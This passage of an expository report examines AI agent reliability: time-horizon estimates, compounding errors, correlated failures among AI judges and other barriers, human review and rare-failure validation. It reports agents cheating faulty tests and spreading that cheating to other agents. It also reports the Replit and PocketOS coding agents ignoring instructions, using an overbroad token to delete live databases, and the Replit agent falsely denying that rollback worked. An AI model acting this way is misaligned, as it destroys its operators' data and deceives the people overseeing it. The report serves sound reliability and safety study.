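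Published hallucination rates are harder to use. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index for rates between 22% and 94% across 26 leading models, but does not name the test or the scoring rule. The test presumably selects hard questions or counts only some of the answers, since nobody would use a model that was wrong on 94% of ordinary questions. The paper also reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4% when the evaluation conditions changed. The retailer could not work out its own agent's error rate from any of these figures.

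The best-known measure for agents comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 METR reported, in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure", that public models had 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

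METR (2026) explains that a horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, since agents are usually much faster than people. Horizon estimates are imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Agents also do substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical commentary, cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on messy real work are far shorter than on METR's tests. This supports the view that errors persist in practice, but a time horizon from one company's internal work may not apply to another's.

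### How small errors add up over a long task

An agent can be very accurate at each step and still fail at most long jobs. If it errs with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of *n* steps without an error is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An agent that errs on 0.1% of steps gets through 1,000 steps without an error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). To reach 99%, it would have to err about once in 100,000 steps. The refund agent mostly avoids this problem because each refund is a short, separate job. But the retailer might also ask an agent to reconcile a month's accounts in 1,000 steps, where one early mistake could spoil all the later work.

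The formula counts every error as a failure, but an agent may correct some of its errors. If it corrects nine in ten, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01% per step, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a lasting error is about 90%.

Checking the work along the way can do even better. Suppose software tests the accounts after every 100 steps and has the agent redo any block with an error. Each block is correct about 90.5% of the time, so the agent runs about 11 blocks on average instead of 10 and ends with correct accounts. This assumes that the check catches every error and that a second attempt is independent of the first.

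The second assumption is doubtful. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding about METR's data, in which agents attempt the same task several times. In 83% of cases, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If attempts were independent, this would happen in about 60% of cases. An agent that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again.

### From 50% reliability to 99%

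A company that wants to rely on an agent needs to know how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time, which is called its 99% horizon. METR does not report this because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Researchers therefore have to estimate the 99% horizon from the 50% one.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to do so. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. If the task takes people time *t* and the agent's 50% horizon is *T*, its chance of success is

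2^(−*t*/*T*).

If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the chance of success. An agent that completes one-day tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time. The horizon for a success rate *s*, meaning the task length at which the agent succeeds at that rate, is *T* × ln(*s*)/ln(0.5), where *T* is the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is therefore about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about 23 minutes when the 50% horizon is 27 hours.

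The early data roughly fit this model. Ord expected the 80% horizon to be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and METR had measured 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within the margin of error. But METR's paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with about 3 times shorter under a constant failure rate. Agents therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks than Ord's model predicts.

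In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave the model up. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

exp(−(*t*/*c*)ᵏ),

where *c* sets the time scale and *k* describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *k* is 1, falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Every AI model had a *k* below 1, and most were near 0.6. METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic, which matches the data slightly better. The curves lie close together at 50% and far apart at 99%.

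| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Weibull with *k* = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |
| Log-logistic, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |

Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" but slightly prefers the Weibull curve, so the 23-minute figure is more likely to be too long than too short. An agent that can do half of 27-hour tasks may reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take people a minute or two.

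The Weibull result does not show that an agent becomes safer the further it gets into a task. Zhao proved that a horizon curve cannot show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose that agents fail half of the tasks at a constant 50% an hour and the other half at a constant 1% an hour. They then fail 25.5% of one-hour tasks. Doubling the length to two hours reduces their successes by only another 17%, because most of the one-hour successes are on easy tasks. The failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within each task.

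Repeated attempts at the same task help separate the two explanations, because large differences between tasks make attempts at the same task more likely to have the same result. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task, and found no clear evidence that it falls for any AI model. For the five strongest models in the older of two data sets, the estimates suggested that it rises, as it would if errors led to further errors.

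In the newer data set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The analysis also assumes that long tasks differ from short ones only in length, which nobody can check with these data. The tasks that take people longest may be harder for AI in other ways.

The estimate of 23 minutes remains unreliable because it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on what happens within each one. But the cause of the errors affects how a company should arrange the work. If errors lead to further errors, an agent will do better on several short jobs, with a check and a fresh start between them, than on one long job. If some tasks are too hard for the agent, breaking them up may not help, and the company should try to identify those tasks and give them to people.

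### Which errors will remain

The proofs do not establish a minimum above zero for a finished agent that can look things up and decline to answer. The limit on birthdays applies to a base model that has only its training text. Like the 2% minimum for the lost-parcel reports, it holds only for a given set of inputs.

Apart from such noise, the evidence supports saying only that AI error rates cannot be reduced to zero in present practice. Developers have lowered them quickly and may continue to do so. In its November report, METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, and assuming a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to that of the 50% horizon, but it has not measured them.

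This weakens any argument that assumes errors are permanent, but the case for containment depends only on the errors that current agents make. A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors, because companies give better agents more to do. If a new model cuts the refund agent's error rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the retailer gives it ten times as many decisions, the number of errors doubles to 1,000 a month.

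## Whether containment measures hold in practice and fail independently

As long as its agent makes errors, the retailer needs barriers to stop most of them from costing money. Suppose a wrong refund has to get past three barriers, and each misses 5% of errors. If the barriers fail independently, an error gets past all three with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. With 500 errors a month, one would get through about every 16 months.

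This multiplication is the main argument for using several barriers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The answer depends heavily on how often the layers fail together. Engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each barrier's failures that come from a cause that defeats the other barriers too. If each of *n* barriers misses a share *p* of errors, the share that gets past all of them is approximately

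β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

If a tenth of each barrier's failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.5% and the second is about 0.009%. About 1 error in 200 then gets through, about 40 times as many as with independent barriers. The retailer then has two or three losses a month.

| Barriers | Errors that get past all of them |
|---|---|
| Three, each missing 5%, independent | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three, with a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 196 |
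| Four, with a tenth of failures shared | 1 in 200 |
| Three, each missing 2.5%, with a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 400 |
| Three, each missing 5%, with a hundredth of failures shared | about 1 in 1,600 |

Adding a fourth barrier barely reduces losses here, but removing most of the shared cause reduces them about eightfold. The retailer therefore needs to know what could cause its barriers to fail together.

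### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The classic test of independence used programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran every program on the same million new tests.

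The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had caused the most trouble, the answers were similar.

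Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry tests. On 429 of a million tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle around three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary.

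Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and any two good programs can outvote it. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest failed on about 416 tests on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting therefore protected very well against one unusually bad program but hardly at all against a mistake that two members shared.

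This was a single programming problem, but a broader test gave a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that voting among five AI-written programs gave 44% of the reliability gain that would have resulted if the programs had failed independently. The figure was below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the test covered 224 problems and 12 models.

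### Language models that share mistakes

The retailer might have a second language model check the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt this kind of check, which is that different models often make the same mistakes. The study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

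Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. If the answer key is wrong, good models that all give the true answer will appear to share an error. Models may also pick the same wrong option because it is more plausible than the others, but those are the mistakes a second model needs to catch.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, using a similarity measure that adjusts for accuracy, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models that judged other models' answers gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a version of the test with known answers.

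Adding more judges helps less than people might expect. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges carry about as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth as many as five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth only about two.

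A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there is no way to tell from the vote which one.

### Combining different kinds of barrier

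Barriers that work in different ways may share fewer failures. Yang (2026) tested this in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* on 1,119 actions an agent might propose, half of which a barrier should have blocked. One barrier was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns, and the others were AI judges.

| Pair of barriers | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
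|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one AI judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. In the formula above, this is a β of nearly 0.5, much worse than the 0.1 assumed for the retailer. Pairs of judges from different companies did little better than pairs from the same company. Pairing a judge with the fixed rules worked better than pairing it with another judge, although the rules alone missed more actions than a judge did.

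Yang also found that improving one barrier may not improve the protection that all the barriers provide together. Extra rules for cloud software cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but three judges working together had already caught every action the new rules blocked. The retailer should therefore measure what gets past all its barriers, because testing each one separately doesn't show this.

Different barriers still have to work on the cases that arise. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions from fields they were not designed for. Yang detected no shared failure between rules and judges but did not prove that they were independent, and no attacker was trying to defeat both. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure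 rates that life-critical software needs.

The same concern applies to the training that makes a model behave well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven safety techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current development: training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and training on a weaker model's answers. All three share five of the seven weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims.

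Dung and Mai found a more promising pair in debate and representation engineering, which have mostly different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the internal signals associated with a concept such as honesty. Developers have yet to show that they can combine the two techniques in a leading model.

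This judgement is based on reasoning rather than measurement. Two techniques with the same weakness may still fail at different times, and the paper's table is inconsistent with its text on whether one technique is vulnerable to deception. But if techniques that normally prevent errors failed together, the barriers outside the model would suddenly have many more errors to catch.

### Agents that copy one another

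Agents that start out independent may stop being so once they read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could either report the fault or break its instructions by cheating to pass the test. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents on six leading models.

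One OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone and 94% of the time after it saw a shared record in which the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Three such agents working separately would all cheat on about 1 problem in 3,000, but this would rise to about 83% of problems if all three had seen an accepted cheat.

Cheating can spread between AI agents even when a reviewer catches it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it there cheated too. A company could therefore keep rejected work out of the records its other agents read.

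It could also pass on warnings. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect may be weaker in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none cheated on the next problem. The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

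### Two deleted databases

Coding agents deleted live databases in two well-known incidents. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. By his account, he had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission. It deleted the live database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

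The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but Replit's rollback function restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan work without changing anything.

The second incident happened to PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates it to 24 April 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it found that a login credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume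 at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

To do so, the agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let anyone who held it delete live data. Railway's interface deleted the data without requiring confirmation. The backups were in the same volume, so a single command removed both the data and the backups in nine seconds.

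The newest separate backup was three months old, and PocketOS staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said Railway normally delayed deletions so that customers could reverse them, but the agent had used an older route without the delay. Railway then added the delay to that route.

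| Barrier | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | The agent ignored them | The agent ignored them |
| Separation of test and live systems | Missing for the database | Present, but the token gave access to live data |
| Limited access | The agent could delete live data | The token allowed far more than its purpose required |
| Delay before deletion | None that stopped the agent | Present on other routes, missing on this one |
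| Backups | Rollback worked, although the agent denied it | Deleted with the data, but the host had another copy |

Crane also published the agent's "confession", in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised caution about details that came from the chatbot. The token and the location of the backups are better evidence because people can check them without asking the agent.

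PocketOS had several of the barriers that designers recommend, but each had a gap that the agent could get through. The backups protected against a failed disk or a mistaken edit, but a command to delete the volume deleted them too. In both incidents, the data survived because the agent had not deleted every copy. We cannot estimate from these cases how often barriers fail, because the news seldom covers barriers that stop an agent.

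### People as a barrier

A person who had to approve the deletion might have stopped either agent. But Anthropic reported in "Claude Code auto mode" (March 2026) that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show that users were careless. To judge human approval as a barrier, we need to know how often people accept harmful requests.

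*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for any check. The chance that a wrong output gets accepted is

P(wrong) × P(accepted, if wrong).

The agent is right 99.5% of the time, so a clerk who approved every refund without reading it would be too. The check would be worthless, because the clerk would miss 100% of the agent's errors.

Rare errors are easier to miss than common ones. In "Rare items often missed in visual searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The retailer's clerks would encounter an error in only one refund in 200, so they might also miss many, though reading an order is a different task from searching a picture.

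People also tend to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. A clerk who sees an AI agent's "approve" beside a refund may therefore repeat the agent's mistake instead of catching it.

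An automatic check can look better or worse depending on how well human reviewers are assumed to perform. One of Yang's AI judges often referred dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. The judge would miss 1.4% of dangerous actions if people stopped all the ones it referred, 9.8% if they stopped none, and about 3.9% if they missed 30% of them, as in the picture search. Yang had no data on the reviewers, and five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether such referrals counted as catches.

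The retailer's random audit can still be useful if its clerks miss some errors. If the agent's error rate rose to 5%, clerks who missed 30% of errors at random would have a 68% chance each day of raising the alarm, compared with 88% for clerks who missed none. The missed errors would raise the average loss before the alarm only from about 11,000 euros to 15,000.

Misses that the clerks share with the agent matter more than random ones. If clerks see the same order and tracking record as the agent, a dishonest customer may fool them all, and auditing more refunds will not help. The clerks would be more independent if they decided before seeing the agent's recommendation and had other evidence, such as a photograph from the courier or a phone call to the customer. Such a review takes longer than two minutes, so the retailer would have to reserve it for large or suspicious refunds.

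The retailer can secretly add refunds it knows to be wrong and measure how many its clerks catch. If clerks catch 70 of 100 planted errors, they probably miss between about 21% and 39% of errors of that kind. The planted refunds need to resemble real mistakes, and the retailer must make sure they are not paid.

### Warnings before an error and repairs after it

A person or program checking a model's work could catch mistakes more easily if the model showed some sign before making them. In *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Ruddell (2026) looked for such a sign in the internal activity of small language models. Of the three models that could follow the test instructions, two showed no detectable sign before settling on a wrong answer. The third, Phi-3-mini, showed a sign 57 tokens (short pieces of text) beforehand.

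That is one or two seconds on ordinary hardware, long enough for software to block an action but not for a person to consider it. The warning signal was also unreliable, appearing in only 17 of 50 runs when Phi-3-mini generated text with some randomness, as many products do.

The evidence is thin because Ruddell works for a company in this field, has not published the formula for the detector, and tested small models on problems where misleading instructions pushed them towards a wrong answer. Larger models may behave differently. But containment is still possible even if a model never gives a warning. The retailer's payment software, for example, can hold a refund for four hours whether or not the agent showed any sign of doubt.

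Companies often take further action after an AI incident. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents and found a response in 6,893 of them. They used a language model to sort the responses into categories and checked samples by hand. About 40% of the labels it assigned fell outside a list that other researchers had compiled from published frameworks. The new categories included switching off a feature, court action, compensation and denying responsibility. Air Canada, for example, suspended its chatbot after having to honour a refund policy that the chatbot had made up.

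The articles describe what companies and governments did, not whether harm fell afterwards, so the paper does not show what works, despite its title. It counts a denial as a response, although a denial protects nobody. The results do suggest that containment plans should cover withdrawing a system and compensating people, which many published frameworks leave out. The retailer could prepare for both by training clerks to take over urgent refunds and setting money aside to compensate customers whose data leaks.

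### Whether protection encourages risk

Even barriers that work might do little good if people respond by taking more risks. In "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation" (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that American safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. In a 1980s trial in Munich, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them.

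Knight and Leveson noted that supporters of N-version programming similarly expected voting to make up for less reliable programs. One suggestion was even to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

People do not always offset added protection by taking more risks. "The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities" (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) found that seat belt laws saved lives and found no significant evidence that they made drivers more reckless. This may be because drivers feel better brakes every time they stop, while a seat belt gives them no such reminder. A company using an AI agent is more like the taxi driver with better brakes, because it knows about its barriers and may have bought them so that it could give the agent more work.

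Taking more risk can still be reasonable. The retailer's barriers reduced its worst daily loss from 2.5 million euros to 200,000. If the retailer lets the agent handle five times as many refunds and raises the limits in proportion, the worst daily loss becomes 1 million euros, still much less than the original 2.5 million. Everyday losses would rise from 30,000 euros a month to 150,000, but the retailer can see that cost and compare it with what it saves on clerks.

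The greater danger is that the retailer overestimates its barriers. Suppose it believes that its three barriers are independent, and switches to a cheaper agent that makes ten times as many errors, or 5,000 a month. It would expect a loss about every seven weeks, but if a tenth of the barriers' failures share a cause, it would have about 25 losses a month. The old agent would have caused the same number with only one of the three barriers, so the new agent's extra errors would cancel the entire benefit of the other two.

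## Whether rare failure rates can be known, and how uncertainty is stated

The retailer would be less likely to overestimate how well its barriers work if it measured how many errors get past all of them. It can do this for everyday errors because there are about 500 a month. It can't do it for a large fault, in which the agent keeps making wrong payments until its money runs out, because it has never had one. People who debate whether to withhold AI systems face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since the failures they worry about most have never happened.

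### What a clean record can show

Suppose an agent fails with the same unknown probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit, called the 95% upper bound, of about

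*p* = 3/*n*.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 in a million, and the tester needs about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back down to one in a million.

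The retailer could run 3 million invented refunds fairly cheaply, on many copies of the agent at once, but checking which refunds were right would be expensive. At two minutes each, clerks would need 100,000 hours, at a cost of 2.5 million euros. If they missed 30% of errors, finding none would show only that the agent's error rate was below 1.4 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster computers have made very long tests feasible. The main doubt now is whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the program that judges the results.

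The trials must also be independent. A large fault might come from a software update that affects every refund in a month, so 100,000 refunds in one month are closer to one trial than to 100,000. If the retailer counts months instead, two years without a large fault put the chance of one in any given month below about 12%. The retailer would need about 300 years without a large fault to show that they happen less than once a century.

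### The arguments of 1993

Aviation engineers faced this problem early, because requirements for critical equipment on airliners allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

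In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait over 1.1 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and they would need several failures for a reliable estimate.

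A system that receives few inputs is easier to test. If it receives one an hour and testers can run each in a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to about 32 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli doubted this would help with aircraft, whose flight computers process ten or more inputs a second. It helps more with the refund agent, which decides about 140 refunds an hour and can run as many copies.

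Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should expect after a clean test. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, they derived the chance that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After two years without a large fault, the retailer would have a 50% chance of two more such years and a 4% chance of a large fault in the next month. An observer with good reasons for optimism could expect better, but that estimate would depend mostly on those reasons rather than on the two-year record. In one example, engineers want to show that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only 1,000 hours. They would need to be almost certain of the claim before the test began.

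### New versions and new uses

These calculations assume that the system stays the same. If the retailer's supplier updates the model every three months, each version handles about 300,000 refunds, and even a perfect record would only show that its failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Three months without a large fault would only show that the monthly chance of one is below 63%.

The record of earlier versions is useful if the new one is similar, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. They also show that if a developer's last *n* products all succeeded, and we started without an opinion, we should expect the next one to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After eight updates without a large fault, the retailer would be 90% confident that the ninth would not have one either.

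Fixing faults improves a program, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and no one can set an upper limit in advance on how much worse it might make the program.

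Changes in use matter as much as changes in the model. Suppose the agent passes 3 million tests based on ordinary refunds, but after Christmas 5% of its work is gift refunds, which the tests left out. If it fails on 1 gift refund in 1,000, those failures alone bring its overall rate to 50 in a million, 50 times the limit the tests seemed to establish. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability describes a product in a particular environment, and they knew of no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

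### Accidents that come from reasonable beliefs

The retailer could add gift refunds to its tests if it thought of them. Sociologist John Downer argues that some gaps are impossible to foresee, because testers can only use what they already believe to decide which features of the world matter. He calls an accident "epistemic" if it happens because engineers held a belief that was logical and well supported but wrong.

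The main example in *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer 2010) is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, an 18-foot strip of the fuselage tore off this Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps. If the skin cracked, one panel was supposed to flap open and release the pressure safely. But salt water had crept between badly bonded metal sheets, and corrosion and fatigue together had weakened them. The designers had never experimented with this exact combination, so the safety tests did not include it.

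Downer (2019) sees the same pattern in the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*. The designers of the plant's flood defences underestimated how large an offshore earthquake, and therefore a tsunami, could be. Regulators checked the defences using models with the same earthquake assumptions, so their checks could not reveal the mistake.

Perrow's normal accidents result from an unlucky combination of small failures, but an epistemic accident can result from one wrong belief. Downer expects epistemic accidents more often in highly innovative systems. They are likely to recur until engineers understand and correct the mistake, because other machines of the same design depend on the same belief.

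It is difficult to prove that any particular accident was unavoidable. American investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme, although the airline protested that it had followed the rules. Downer also accepts that seismologists may have known better about Fukushima by the time of the accident. But the general argument can hold even if some examples don't. If the retailer's engineers believe that a courier's scan proves delivery, they may design the agent to trust scans and also use scans to decide which test refunds were right. The agent would then pass its tests no matter how often couriers scanned the wrong door.

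Airliners are nevertheless very reliable, and their makers' predictions have mostly come true. Downer, who argues that such predictions cannot work in principle, attributes their success to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from an enormous number of flights. AI developers have less opportunity to learn this way because they replace their models so often.

### The reactor study that understated its uncertainty

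Reactor engineers could not wait for enough accidents to measure how often they happen, so they tried to calculate the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the events that would lead to it. Early attempts failed. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes work at General Electric in the 1950s, where none of the statisticians or engineers understood both reactors and statistics. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission began a larger attempt under Norman Rasmussen of MIT, which took three years and cost about $4 million.

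Rasmussen's team used event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which work back from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. For example, if a cooling pump and its backup fail independently, each one time in 100, a fault tree gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail.

The summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, put an average American's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, with 100 plants running. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five either way, which is a narrow range for accidents that had never happened. With that uncertainty, an estimate of 1 in a million would mean somewhere between 1 in 5 million and 1 in 200,000.

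Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated the uncertainty but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. The study's team had also given no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, an omission that would have made the risk look too high.

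Defenders of the study agreed that it understated its uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen also accepted the criticism.

NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) informed Congress that in January 1979 the agency had withdrawn its endorsement of the summary and stopped treating the overall risk figure as reliable. The NRC still supported wider use of the method, such as for comparing designs. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. NRC historians note that the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident. The study had been more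 useful for finding weak points than for calculating the total risk.

Lewis and colleagues recommended that, where data are inadequate, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what can only be roughly bounded. Risk analysts have since developed several ways to state these limits.

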